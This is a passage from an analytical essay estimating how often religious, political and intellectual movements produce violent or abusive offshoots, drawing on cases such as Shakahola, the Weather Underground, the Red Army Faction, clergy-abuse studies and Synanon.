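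Sutton and Chaves's own list is another candidate, because they chose denominations without regard to harm. But it leaves out any denomination that never reached 1,000 members. The Solar Temple had about 500 members in 1989, and Heaven's Gate had just over 200 in the mid-1970s, so neither would have qualified even if it had been Protestant. If a researcher checked all 178 denominations and found that none had ever organised a killing, the upper bound by the rule of three would be 3 ÷ 9,358, or about 0.3 violent groups per 1,000 denomination-years. The rough estimate for new American religions is 0.25, which is below that bound, so even a century without killings wouldn't be enough to show that mainstream Protestants were less prone to killing than new religions are.

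### The Shakahola deaths

Bromley and Melton's count of twenty groups probably understates the number worldwide. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, scholars have systematically studied virtually none of the many new religions outside the West, and most small groups in the West also remain unstudied. Two of the deadliest cases of the past 30 years happened in Africa. One was in Uganda, where about 780 members of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God died by murder or suicide in 2000. Bromley and Melton say they had too little information to analyse the case properly, which Bromley later attributed to the remote location and the lack of a systematic investigation.

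The other case is in Kenya, where police began uncovering bodies in Shakahola Forest, near the coast, in April 2023. Paul Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, had settled followers of his Good News International Church there. Prosecutors said that he had told them to starve themselves and their children to reach heaven before the world ended. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights puts the number of bodies at 448. Many had decomposed so badly that investigators could identify only 26, according to KSL's *Kenyan starvation cult leader convicted in deaths of nearly 200 children*.

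On 19 October 2026 a court in Mombasa found Mackenzie and about 30 others guilty of murdering 190 children and one adult. On 6 November the judge sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison, 100 for murder by starvation and 100 for direct homicide. The Straits Times' *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (2026) reports that 28 accomplices received between 10 and 160 years. The lawyer for Mackenzie and most of the others said he would appeal. Prosecutors also accuse Mackenzie of directing, from detention, the deaths of 52 people in a village about 18 miles from the forest. He has pleaded not guilty in that case and denies further charges over the forest deaths, including terrorism-related ones.

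The verdict changes how a researcher should record the case. Early accounts said the church's members had starved themselves, which would make it an organised suicide. Mackenzie argued that he had forced nobody, but the court rejected this defence, and the judge said that people who tried to break the fast were beaten and tied up. At least 191 of the deaths should therefore be counted as homicides. The trial didn't cover the other deaths, and some of the adults may have fasted willingly.

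Shakahola also shows how a dangerous group can drop off a list. Police searched Mackenzie's premises in 2017, and the authorities closed his church in 2019, after which he moved to the forest. A researcher who listed Kenya's open churches in 2020 would probably have left his out, three years before the bodies were found. Without a reliable list of such groups, adding Shakahola and the Ugandan movement to the numerator makes the worldwide count more complete but doesn't help estimate a worldwide rate.

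### Harm that a count of deaths misses

A count of mass deaths leaves out other violence and abuse, such as beating children, keeping them from doctors or murdering a single defector. Researchers who use a broader definition find many more groups. Harvey's research on abuse, for instance, began with 200 movements, compared with Bromley and Melton's twenty.

The Branch Davidians show how much a count of deaths can miss. In 1989 their leader, David Koresh, began to teach that he must father children with women in the community, and some of those he chose were legally minors. The Texas child protection agency investigated but couldn't document abuse. A researcher who counted only deaths would have classed the Davidians as harmless until the day of the raid in February 1993, and might always have done so if the raid had never happened. Mackenzie forbade his followers to send their children to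 school or to go to hospital when they were ill. The same researcher would have had no reason to record these rules as harm unless somebody died because of them.

Bromley and Melton argue that people greatly overestimate how violent new religions are because they treat a few extreme cases as typical. They worry that governments have used such cases to draw up profiles of "dangerous" groups and widen their own powers. Bromley adds that newspapers are more likely to mention a killer's religion when it is unfamiliar, and that they widely report rumours of a coming mass suicide but seldom report that it didn't happen. In the late 1990s such rumours surrounded Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that had moved to Texas, and the Concerned Christians, a Colorado group that Israel expelled, but neither committed mass suicide. Members of new religions have also often been the victims of abductions, armed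 attacks and provocative police raids, and Bromley says they have nearly always responded by going to court.

The reply is persuasive about killing. Even if the inflated figure of 2.7 per cent were correct, more than 97 in 100 new religions would have no mass deaths, and with the better-matched figure it would be more than 99. But the argument doesn't apply to abuse. Rumours of mass suicide make killing look more common than it is, whereas beatings and sexual abuse often stay hidden for years, so the public may well underestimate them. A parent whose daughter has joined a small sect has little reason to expect another Jonestown, but the low rate of mass deaths doesn't show whether the sect's leaders mistreat her.

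## Counting violent offshoots of political and activist movements

Several researchers who study political violence have compiled lists of both peaceful and violent cases, which gives their field an advantage over the study of new religions. The rates they find are much higher than the rough 0.5 per cent for new American religions. But most of the lists cover people who were trying to bring down a government, win independence or defend a mistreated minority, often in countries where the state used force against them.

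### Campaigns against governments

The best-known list is NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), which covers mass campaigns to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede from a state. The first version has 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, 217 violent and 106 nonviolent. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and marches, and its leaders discouraged violence.

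Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, found that 48 of 106 nonviolent campaigns (45 per cent) took place while an armed group was also fighting. In 29 cases (27 per cent of the 106), the armed group came from within the campaign and killed at least one opponent, as in the South African movement against apartheid. In the other 19 (18 per cent), a separate armed group was active in the same country. The Philippine uprising of 1983 to 1986, for example, took place during an insurgency.

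The most relevant figure for a study of offshoots is 27 per cent, the share of campaigns that had a violent offshoot (95 per cent Wilson interval 20 to 37 per cent). The share of offshoots that turned violent must be far lower, because a mass campaign can contain hundreds of unions, student groups and local committees. If each campaign had 100 offshoots, each with an independent chance of about 0.3 per cent of turning violent, about 27 per cent of campaigns would have a violent one.

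The list also omits two kinds of movement. A movement whose armed wing took over completely would probably be among the 217 violent campaigns, and leaving such movements out makes violent offshoots look rarer than they were. Small campaigns that failed without attracting attention are also missing. They were presumably less likely to have armed wings than the famous ones, so leaving them out makes violent offshoots look more common.

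Ryckman (2020), in *A Turn to Violence*, used a later version of NAVCO to ask how often the whole campaign changes character. This version follows each campaign year by year from 1945 to 2006 and requires at least 1,000 participants. Nearly 20 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns adopted violence as their main tactic at some point. There were 26 such switches in 340 campaign-years:

26 ÷ 340 = 0.076 per year

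That is 76 per 1,000 campaign-years (interval 53 to 110), about ten times the rate at which Protestant denominations split. Armed wings were much more common than switches. The movement had a violent faction or its own parallel army in 49 per cent of campaign-years, so in most years a campaign with armed members stayed mainly nonviolent.

Algeria is Ryckman's main example of a campaign that switched to violence. The Islamic Salvation Front, a broad party whose leaders mostly favoured elections, won about 48 per cent of the vote in the first round of the parliamentary election of December 1991. The state cancelled the second round, arrested tens of thousands of members and banned the party. Few of the party's voters took up arms, and those who did came largely from its radical fringe and rallied around an armed Islamist group that dated from 1982. NAVCO records the campaign as nonviolent in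 1992 and violent in 1993, but it would be more accurate to say that a small armed faction continued after most of the peaceful majority had stopped taking part. Ryckman finds that campaigns are more likely to switch when they already have an armed faction and have won few concessions.

Chenoweth and Schock found that having an armed group alongside a nonviolent campaign had no significant effect on the campaign's success once they allowed for other factors. They also found that campaigns with an armed group drew roughly 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with 100,000 for those without one, but they warn that poor turnout could have led some members to take up arms, rather than the reverse.

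Both counts stop in 2006. According to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, nonviolent campaigns became more popular in the 2010s but succeeded less often. If lack of progress does encourage violence, the rate of switching may now be higher than the old figure.

### Organisations that represent minorities

The Minorities at Risk project counts individual organisations instead of whole campaigns. It listed political organisations in the Middle East and North Africa that claimed to represent an ethnic minority between 1980 and 2004. Each had to be active for at least three consecutive years and beyond the local level, and the project excluded any that a government had created. Organisations qualified whether or not they were violent, so the list is a fair denominator for organisations that lasted, but it misses groups that broke up within a year or two.

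The share of organisations that used violence fell from 56 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent (about 13 organisations) in 2004, according to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The number of active organisations grew from 39 in 1980 to 96 in 2004, so some of the fall may have come from new peaceful organisations joining the list rather than old ones giving up violence.

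The figure for 1986 is doubtful. Asal and Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Ethnic Conflict*, used the same project's data on 118 organisations and report that the share using violence in a given year was above 20 per cent for a long period and passed 30 per cent in some years. They treat 30 per cent as remarkably high, which would be odd if the peak had been 56 per cent. The two counts may have used different definitions of violence. The decline is more certain than the 1986 figure, since START's *The Use of Violence by Ethnopolitical Organizations* also describes a decline.

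The share of organisations that use violence in a given year is lower than the share that ever use it, because organisations change tactics. The Fatah Revolutionary Council in Lebanon attacked civilians or security forces in 12 of the 25 years from 1980 to 2004, stopping and starting more than once. Some splinter groups are more peaceful than their parent organisations. The Jordanian People's Democratic Party came out of the militant Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, but Asal and Wilkenfeld record no violence by the party from its founding in 1989.

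*What Explains Ethnic Organizational Violence?* (Asal and Phillips, 2018) covers 271 organisations in Eastern Europe and Russia between 1989 and 2006. Forty-seven of them, or 17 per cent, used violence in at least one year, but only about 7 per cent of all organisation-years were violent. The second figure counts a group again for each year it used violence. The main analysis covers up to 2,384 organisation-years, so counting only the first violent year of each of the 47 groups gives roughly 20 per 1,000 organisation-years. This rate is approximate because some of the organisations may have been violent before 1989.

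That rate is 80 times the estimate of 0.25 violent groups per 1,000 group-years for new American religions, but this doesn't show that ethnic politics is 80 times as dangerous, because most of the gap could come from the definitions. The religious figure includes only groups responsible for several deaths, while Asal and Phillips count any year in which an organisation used violence as a strategy, whether or not anybody died.

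Some lists of violent and peaceful groups cannot be used to calculate how often groups turn violent. A project run by START includes data on 60 white supremacist organisations in the United States, half of which have been violent at some time. The researchers wanted to find out what distinguishes the violent ones, so they may have chosen similar numbers of violent and peaceful organisations. If they did, the 50 per cent reflects how they built the sample, not how often such organisations turn violent.

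### Much sabotage and few deaths

In 2004 a senior FBI official told the US Senate that animal rights extremism and "ecoterrorism" were the bureau's highest domestic terrorism priority. Carson (2010), in a doctoral dissertation, *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, collected 1,056 such crimes in the United States from 1970 to 2007. They peaked at 159 in 2001 and had fallen by 82 per cent by 2007. Of the 1,056 incidents, 731 (69 per cent) involved property damage, and 622 (59 per cent) met the definition of terrorism in the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide record of attacks. But Carson concluded that few involved physical violence or the threat of it.

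Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012) later published an analysis of the same subject and period. In Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), the political scientists Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde break down what appears to be their revised list of 1,069 crimes:

| Type of crime | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a facility | 933 | 87.3% |
| Bombing or explosion | 55 | 5.1% |
| Armed assault | 44 | 4.1% |
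| Unarmed assault | 30 | 2.8% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0.3% |
| Unknown | 4 | 0.4% |

These categories describe the kind of attack, not its result, so they are only a rough guide to how often people were hurt. If every assault and assassination had injured somebody and no other attack had, 7 per cent of attacks would have caused injury. The true share could be lower, because an assault may injure nobody, or higher, because sabotage can injure people. In 1987 a California sawmill worker, George Alexander, nearly died when a saw hit a spike in a log.

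The number of killings is uncertain too. Carson includes the 1990 murder of Hyram Kitchen, the dean of a veterinary school in Tennessee, among the movement's attacks, although the case remains unsolved. If the movement committed all three assassinations attributed to it, they make up 0.3 per cent of incidents (exact interval 0.1 to 0.8 per cent).

Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde also compiled a worldwide list of 5,578 crimes by animal rights activists from 2003 to 2010. It includes 3,695 acts of vandalism, 247 arsons and 80 bombs, but no assassinations. By the rule of three, the rate of assassination was probably below about 1 in 1,900 crimes. However, they took the incidents from the website of an activist magazine, which got most of its information from the activists themselves. Activists are less likely to publicize a killing than a release of mink, so the absence of assassinations from the list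 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The share of these crimes that counts as terrorism depends heavily on the definition. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde count an act as terrorism only if it makes people fear for their physical safety, and they estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of the movement's crimes qualify. Carson puts the share at 59 per cent. *Examining Extremism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, leaves out vandalism and counts just 82 animal rights attacks and plots. The number of people hurt or killed is a better measure for comparing movements because it doesn't depend on how terrorism is defined.

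None of this gives a rate per group, because the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, the two names most often attached to the attacks, are labels that any small cell can use. START's *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (2013) counts 239 arsons and bombings under the two names from 1995 to 2010. In a related study, START found that 59 offenders committed 147 crimes over the same years, or about two and a half each. At that rate, a thousand crimes may be the work of a few hundred people, a small fraction of those who care about animals or forests. Most of the cells would be classed under property damage.

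### From Students for a Democratic Society to the Weather Underground

The counts above show how common violence was, but not how a small armed group comes out of a large peaceful movement. Two student movements of the 1960s are the usual examples. They are famous because of the armed groups that came out of them, so they can illustrate the process but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

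Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) started in 1960 as a small left-wing group in the United States and grew fast after it began opposing the Vietnam War. By 1969 it had about 300 campus chapters and at least 30,000 supporters, with some estimates as high as 100,000. The chapters mostly engaged in ordinary student politics, such as marches, sit-ins and meetings.

SDS split at its national convention in Chicago in June 1969. Progressive Labor, a Maoist party, had recruited heavily inside SDS and brought a large, disciplined bloc of delegates. The national leaders and their allies walked out, declared Progressive Labor expelled and elected their own officers. A faction called Weatherman, which wanted to fight the American state at home, took over the national office. That October it called supporters to Chicago to fight the police. It hoped for thousands, but a few hundred came. Early in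 1970 it closed the office and went into hiding with perhaps a hundred members. If that estimate is right, between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of SDS ended up in the Weather Underground.

In March 1970 three members of the Weather Underground died in a New York townhouse when a bomb they were preparing went off. They had planned to kill people with it at a dance at an army base, which is the clearest reason to class the group as violent. Its reputation for damaging only property owes a good deal to that accident, because afterwards the leaders chose to bomb empty buildings and give warnings first. The group claimed about 25 bombings before it fell apart in the mid-1970s, and none of those killed anyone.

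In 1981 several former members of the Weather Underground joined members of the Black Liberation Army in an armoured-car robbery in which a guard and two police officers died. The Weather Underground no longer existed by then, so these deaths are attributable to a successor group. Counting that group as another offshoot of SDS is a matter of judgement, since twelve years and at least two reorganisations separated it from the Chicago convention.

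SDS had many other offshoots, including small communist parties, women's groups and a remnant that Progressive Labor ran until the mid-1970s. Hardly any of them hurt people. The main exception was the National Caucus of Labor Committees, which Lyndon LaRouche built out of an SDS faction. In 1973 he sent its members to beat up Communist Party members and other left-wing rivals. The group is much less famous than the Weather Underground, so a count based on notoriety would probably miss it.

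### From the West German student movement to the Red Army Faction

The German Socialist Student League (SDS) was the student wing of the Social Democratic Party until the party cut ties with it in 1961. It had only about 2,500 members at its height in 1968, though the protests it helped to organise drew tens of thousands. Two shootings radicalised many of the protesters. In June 1967 a West Berlin policeman killed a student, Benno Ohnesorg, at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran, and in April 1968 a young right-wing extremist shot and badly wounded Rudi Dutschke, the movement's best-known speaker.

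The Red Army Faction did not split from the student league, which dissolved itself in March 1970 after long quarrels over strategy. Two months later an armed group freed Andreas Baader, who was serving a sentence for setting fires in two Frankfurt department stores, and badly wounded a library employee. Perhaps two dozen people joined the group at the start. Some, such as the journalist Ulrike Meinhof, had once belonged to the student league, but Baader had never been a student activist in the usual sense.

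In May 1972 the Red Army Faction's bombs killed four American soldiers, and the police caught most of the group's founders within weeks. New recruits, many of whom had campaigned on behalf of the prisoners, carried out most of the later killings, including several murders of officials and business leaders in 1977. The group had killed more than 30 people by the time it announced its dissolution in 1998. Estimates of its total membership over its 28 years usually run from 60 to 80.

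Dividing 60 or 80 by 2,500 gives about 3 per cent, at least ten times the American figure, but the comparison is unfair. Many of the later members were children in 1968, and the wider West German movement was much larger than the league. Comparing the number of violent groups would be fairer. Two other groups with roots in the same protests, the 2 June Movement and the Revolutionary Cells, also killed people, so West Germany had at least three, compared with one or two in the United States. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference. If each movement had been expected to produce two violent groups on average, it would have had a 41 per cent chance of producing one or none and a 32 per cent chance of producing three or more.

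Most West German student activists did not join violent groups. Thousands joined Maoist parties, which advocated revolution for a decade but did not start one. Others joined the Social Democrats' youth wing or helped to found the Greens.

### A large movement chosen by its size

One way to choose a comparison without hindsight is to take the cause behind the largest demonstration of the 1980s in each of the same two countries. In both countries, that cause was opposition to nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, many of them to support a freeze on new weapons, and several hundred thousand gathered in Bonn in October 1983 to protest against new American missiles.

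Neither movement has a known offshoot that killed anyone. The American movement overlapped with the Plowshares activists, mostly Catholic pacifists, who broke into weapons plants and damaged missile parts but injured nobody. In December 1982 a man who opposed nuclear weapons threatened to blow up the Washington Monument, and police shot him dead. He had no explosives, and because he acted alone, he belongs in the tally of individuals. The Red Army Faction attacked American bases in West Germany during the same years, but it was more than a decade older than the missile protests, so it can't be an offshoot of them.

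The result depends on the geographic area the rule covers. In October 1982 a Canadian group called Direct Action bombed a Toronto factory that made parts for cruise missiles, injuring ten people. If the rule had covered all of North America, the anti-nuclear movement would have had an offshoot that at least came close to counting as violent.

The clean record in the two countries is also weaker evidence than it seems. Treating the Weather Underground as one violent group among 300 SDS chapters gives a rate of 0.3 per cent, with an exact confidence interval that reaches 1.8 per cent. If the freeze movement had 300 local committees and none turned violent, the upper bound on its rate would be 1 per cent by the rule of three, so the two movements could have had the same underlying rate. The comparison does show that a very large movement can believe human survival is at stake without producing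 a group that kills people.

### The rates side by side

| Data set | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Schock | 106 nonviolent campaigns against governments or for independence, worldwide, 1900–2006 | 27% had an armed wing that killed; 45% had an armed group of any kind alongside |
| Ryckman | Nonviolent campaigns of the same type, 1945–2006 | Nearly 20% became mainly violent; 76 switches per 1,000 campaign-years |
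| Minorities at Risk, Middle East, from START | Ethnic political organisations, 96 of them in 2004 | 14% used violence in 2004; a disputed 56% in 1986 |
| Asal and Phillips | 271 ethnic political organisations, Eastern Europe and Russia, 1989–2006 | 17% ever used violence; 7% of organisation-years were violent |
| Carson | 1,056 environmental and animal rights crimes, United States, 1970–2007 | 59% met a definition of terrorism; few involved physical violence |
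| Revised US list, from Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde | 1,069 crimes, same causes and period | 7% were assaults or assassinations; 0.3% were assassinations |

The mean of 27, 20, 14, 17 and 0.3 per cent, about 16 per cent, is not a meaningful rate because the figures measure different things. The first two are shares of mass campaigns, the next two are shares of organisations, and the last is a share of crimes. The thresholds also differ, ranging from any use of violence to a killing.

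Even if all the rates used the same unit, they would be hard to compare because the movements were in such different situations. The governments in Chenoweth and Schock's data average −3 on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Ryckman notes that about 90 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns in NAVCO met with repression at some point. Their members often couldn't vote the government out, and soldiers shot at some of them. People who campaign for animals or against missiles in a democracy can lobby, sue, stand for office or simply give up, so the rates for campaigns against regimes are probably far too high to apply to their movements.

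None of these data sets samples ordinary advocacy groups in long-established democracies, which would be the most useful comparison for a movement of donors, researchers and online debaters. Chenoweth and Schock mention that the sociologist William Gamson randomly sampled 53 groups that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Researchers could apply his method to groups founded since 1945 and record which of them hurt people. This would give a more relevant rate than any in the table.

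## Measuring abuse in spiritual, therapeutic and intellectual communities

Counting abusive groups requires different methods from counting violent ones because many victims of abuse tell nobody. Dreßing, Hoell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual Violence Against Children and Adolescents*, asked German adults about any sexual violence they had suffered while growing up. Of those who had suffered it, 37.4 per cent had never told anyone before the questionnaire, and only 7.4 per cent said anyone had filed criminal charges.

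Victims who report abuse often wait decades to do so. In John Jay College's study of Catholic clergy in the United States, *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors* (2004), fewer than 13 per cent of allegations were made in the year the abuse allegedly began, and more than a quarter were made over 30 years later. A group founded ten years ago can therefore look harmless because its victims haven't spoken yet.

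Other members may also know about abuse and keep quiet. Bell's *Scandals in Emerging Western Buddhism* describes Vajradhatu, a Buddhist organisation founded in Colorado in 1973, where the founder's inner circle vowed not to discuss his behaviour. His successor had unprotected sex with members for years while knowing that he was HIV-positive. Some directors also knew and did nothing for some time. One of the young men involved infected his girlfriend and later died of AIDS.

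Abuse is in one respect easier to study than killing, because it is much more common. In the German survey, 12.7 per cent of about 3,000 respondents had suffered sexual violence before adulthood, mostly outside any religious setting. A survey of that size would probably not find any survivors of an attempted murder by a religious group.

### Counting from church files

The US bishops' conference paid for the John Jay study, which John Jay College says aimed to count every accused priest without sampling. Researchers sent questionnaires about church records to every diocese and religious order. The dioceses that replied had 97 per cent of diocesan priests, and the orders that replied had about 80 per cent of priests in orders. Between 1950 and 2002, 4,392 of 109,694 priests (4.0 per cent) faced an allegation of abusing a minor, excluding allegations that were withdrawn or shown to be false.

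The figure presumably includes some innocent priests, but it leaves out every priest whose victims never complained to the church, which is probably a much larger error. Two-thirds of the allegations had arrived since 1993, so the same study at the end of 1992 would have found only a third of them. The count kept rising after publication. According to an editor's note in America's *Facts, Myths and Questions* (2004), over 5,000 priests had been accused by the end of 2005, about 4.6 per cent of the original total of priests.

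Court records would have missed far more. John Jay College found that the police had heard about only 14 per cent of the accused priests and that courts had convicted at least 138. A researcher who counted only convictions would have put the share of abusers at about one priest in 800, rather than one in 25.

Rates from other countries are similar but not strictly comparable. *A profile of French clergymen who sexually assaulted victims and a review* gives rates of 4.2 to 4.4 per cent for German clergy between 1946 and 2014, and 7 per cent for Australian clergy between 1950 and 2010. The Australian figure comes from victims' testimony, so the gap may reflect the method as much as a difference in how often clergy committed abuse.

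### Asking the public

Surveys can reach victims who never complained. An independent commission (CIASE), set up at the request of the French Catholic Church, appealed for testimony, searched archives and had a polling company question 28,010 adults online. The summary of its report, *Sexual Violence in the Catholic Church* (2021), estimates from the survey that about 216,000 people now living in France had been abused as children by clergy or members of religious orders. *The numbers* (2021) gives a margin of 50,000 either way. The commission identified 2,700 victims from testimony and another 4,800 from archives and press cuttings, according to MyJoyOnline. The survey estimate is about 29 times as large as those two counts combined.

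The gap probably exists both because most victims never came forward and because surveys tend to exaggerate how common rare experiences are. The estimate amounts to about 0.4 per cent of French adults. If the true share were 0.2 per cent, 56 mistaken or frivolous answers among the 28,010 would be enough to double it. The sample also wasn't random, since the company filled quotas from people willing to answer online, so the stated margin of error doesn't cover every likely error.

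The commission's estimates of abusers and victims are hard to reconcile. *What the French abuse report says* gives the commission's estimate, based on archives and testimony, of 2,900 to 3,200 abusers since 1950, or 2.5 to 2.8 per cent of clergy. Its estimate of victims would then mean an average of about 70 per abuser. In the American files, even the 149 priests with more than ten accusers averaged about 20 each. Either the French estimate of abusers is much too low, the estimate of victims is much too high, or both.

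German surveys give some support to the French estimate of victims. *Different Contexts of Sexual Abuse* (Witt, 2022) found that seven of 2,510 people reported childhood abuse by a priest or pastor. The published rate is 0.21 per cent, and the exact confidence interval for seven cases runs from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Dreßing and colleagues wrote to 10,000 people drawn at random from official registers of residents, and 30.2 per cent took part. A church was the setting in 4.2 per cent of cases. This apparently means 4.2 per cent of those who had suffered sexual violence, which would be about 0.5 per cent of all respondents. The invitation mentioned sexual violence, so victims may have been more willing than others to reply.

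Adults are victims too. Chaves and Garland (2009), in *The prevalence of clergy sexual advances toward adults in their congregations*, used a random survey of American adults that let people answer the sensitive questions in private. Of the women who attended services at least monthly, 3.1 per cent said a leader of their own congregation had made a sexual advance to them since they turned 18. An advance isn't necessarily abuse, so the figure may overstate the harm. But it leaves out women who stopped attending because of what happened, a weakness of any survey of current members.

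### Asking spiritual teachers

In 1985 Jack Kornfield, an American meditation teacher, published a survey of spiritual teachers' sexual relations with their students. *Rising Up to End Sexual Abuse in Buddhist Communities* (Bartone, 2015) reports the results, taken from a later book. Kornfield interviewed 54 teachers, of whom 45 were Buddhist and nine Hindu or Jain. Sixty-three per cent of all the teachers, and over 85 per cent of those who were not celibate, had had sexual contact with students. Both percentages fit 34 teachers, out of 54 in total and about 39 who were not celibate.

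The 54 teachers were not a random sample, so the result can't be generalized to other teachers with a known margin of error. It would count a teacher who married a student as well as one who pressured dozens, so it isn't a rate of abuse. Some teachers may have hidden affairs from an interviewer who was also a colleague. Bartone compares the result with studies in which 10 to 30 per cent of clergy had been sexually involved with congregants, but doesn't show that those studies used the same question. The survey does show that sex between teachers and students was common among the people Kornfield interviewed.

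Kornfield later made a claim about groups rather than teachers. Bell quotes him as saying in 1988 that upheavals over teachers' behaviour and abuse had occurred at "dozens (if not the majority)" of the major Buddhist and Hindu centres in America. Kornfield knew these centres well but did not list them, and the upheavals Bell describes involved drinking and money as well as sex. Anyone with a directory of the centres open in 1985 could test the claim.

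### Asking people who left

Former members can describe what current members may deny or fear to report, but it is hard to find a fair sample of them. *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (Dave, Stein and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 105 people about 36 groups. Coercive control is a pattern of threats, isolation and surveillance that makes someone dependent and obedient. The charity that ran the survey wants the law on coercive control to cover groups.

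Of the 71 people who answered the questions about sexual contact, 12 (17 per cent) said that someone in the group had raped them. If none of the 34 who skipped those questions had been raped, the share would be 11 per cent. People with bad experiences were probably the most likely to take part, so neither figure shows how common rape is among members of such groups. The survey covered about 2 per cent of the 1,500 to 2,000 cultic groups that the charity estimates exist in Britain.

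Public inquiries that appeal for evidence have the same problem. In the Australian questionnaire published by the Parliament of Victoria, 32.2 per cent of 317 respondents reported physical violence or sexual abuse in their group. About 15 per cent of respondents described the experience of someone close to them, and several may have described the same group. Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, called the inquiry's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. Such inquiries can still find victims and documents that no survey would reach. They become much more useful for estimating prevalence when they add a population survey, as the French commission did.

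A poll of the general public doesn't rely on people coming forward, but it has to define the groups. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think the average person is susceptible to cult recruitment* reports that 3 per cent of 2,232 American adult citizens polled in October 2025 said they had joined a coercive or cult-like group. The respondents came from a panel of volunteers, weighted to resemble the population, and decided for themselves what was cult-like. About a quarter of them called the Democratic Party a cult. Definitions are also a problem in better-studied areas. AIFS, an Australian family research institute, reports that between 7.5 and 28 per cent of people in general population studies may have experienced coercive control of any kind.

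| Study | Denominator | Sample | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Jay College | 109,694 US priests | Intended as a complete count | 4.0% accused | Too low |
| CIASE | 28,010 French adults | Online quotas, not random | About 0.4% abused by clergy as children | Unclear |
| Dreßing and colleagues | 3,012 German residents aged 18 to 59 | Random; 30.2% replied | 12.7% suffered sexual violence in any setting | Unclear |
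| Chaves and Garland | US women attending services at least monthly | Random | 3.1% received a sexual advance | Misses women who left |
| Kornfield, from Bartone | 54 spiritual teachers | Not random | 63% had sexual contact with students | Unclear; not a measure of abuse |
| Dave and colleagues | 71 people who answered | Not random | 17% raped | Too high for members in general |
| Parliament of Victoria | 317 questionnaires | Not random | 32.2% reported violence or sexual abuse | Too high for members in general |
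| YouGov | 2,232 US adult citizens | Weighted volunteers | 3% had joined a cult-like group | Unclear |

None of these results measures the share of groups that are abusive. The share of groups with an abusive leader depends heavily on how many leaders each group has. If every leader independently had a 4 per cent chance of being an abuser, 4 per cent of groups with one leader would contain an abuser, compared with 34 per cent of groups with ten. There is also little reason to expect the rate for priests, who are supervised by a bishop, to apply to teachers who have no supervisor.

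### Abusive groups from intellectual movements

There is even less evidence on intellectual movements. Nobody appears to have counted the institutes, reading circles and small parties that came out of movements such as psychoanalysis or Marxism, let alone recorded which of them were abusive. Several individual cases are well documented, however.

Saul Newton and Jane Pearce, a married couple, founded **the Sullivan Institute** in New York in 1957 after leaving the William Alanson White Institute, a respected psychoanalytic training centre. They named it after the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who had died in 1949. Pearce was a doctor, but Newton had no formal training as a therapist.

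Saul Newton and the other leaders of the Sullivan Institute taught that the nuclear family caused most mental illness. Therapists urged patients to break with their parents, move into shared flats with other patients and avoid exclusive relationships. By the 1970s several hundred people lived this way. The leaders eventually decided who could have children and how much time parents could spend with them, and some children were sent to boarding school very young. Therapists slept with patients, and former patients said that Newton had demanded sex during therapy sessions. In the 1980s parents who had left went to court for custody of their children, and the resulting publicity led the group to break up around the time of Newton's death in 1991, after 34 years.

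**Synanon** came from the self-help movement for addicts. Charles Dederich, a member of Alcoholics Anonymous, founded it in California in 1958 as a residential programme for drug users. In its main practice, a group session called the Game, members attacked one another's faults as harshly as they liked. Politicians and psychologists praised the results. Dederich later decided that addicts could never safely leave, and began recruiting people who had never been addicted. Well over a thousand people lived in Synanon's communities by the early 1970s, and it declared itself a religion soon afterwards.

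In 1977 Dederich pressed men in Synanon to have vasectomies, pregnant women to have abortions and married couples to change partners. Members beat up defectors and outsiders, and in 1978 two of them tried to kill a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon. Dederich and the two men pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder. Synanon lost its tax exemption and closed in 1991, after 33 years. It counts as both abusive and violent. Former members helped to start other treatment programmes, including Daytop Village in New York, and any estimate of the share of Synanon's offshoots that became abusive or violent would need to include these programmes in the total.

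**Ayn Rand's inner circle** is harder to classify. It was the core of a new movement rather than an offshoot of an old one, though Rand had earlier ties to American free-market conservatives. Rand, a Russian-American novelist, called her philosophy Objectivism and held that reason was people's only means of knowledge. From about 1950, a dozen or so admirers met at her New York flat. One of them, Nathaniel Branden, founded an institute in 1958 whose lectures reached thousands of students.

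Rand and Branden, who was 25 years younger, began an affair in the mid-1950s with their spouses' knowledge and hid it from the rest of the circle. Branden also acted as therapist to several members. Members who disagreed with Rand, sometimes only about music or painting, could face interrogation about their irrationality, and some were expelled. In 1968 Rand discovered that Branden was involved with another woman. She denounced him in her magazine, the institute closed and members had to take sides. The original circle had lasted about 18 years.

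Much of the evidence comes from memoirs by Branden and his former wife, both of whom Rand had expelled, and some of her admirers dispute it. Members had their own homes and jobs, and nobody was physically hurt. The repeated humiliation might qualify the circle as abusive, but a careful researcher would mark the case as borderline and report the rate of abusive groups with and without it.

The Democratic Workers Party was one of many small Marxist parties to come out of the American New Left. A former sociology professor and a group of other women founded it in San Francisco in 1974. It had perhaps 150 full members at its height. They worked extremely long days, handed over most of their income and sat through sessions in which comrades attacked their middle-class failings. The leader drank heavily and was exempt from the discipline. Late in 1985, while she was abroad, members began to compare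 their experiences openly. They expelled her and voted to dissolve the party. Janja Lalich, a senior member who later became a sociologist, has written the fullest account.

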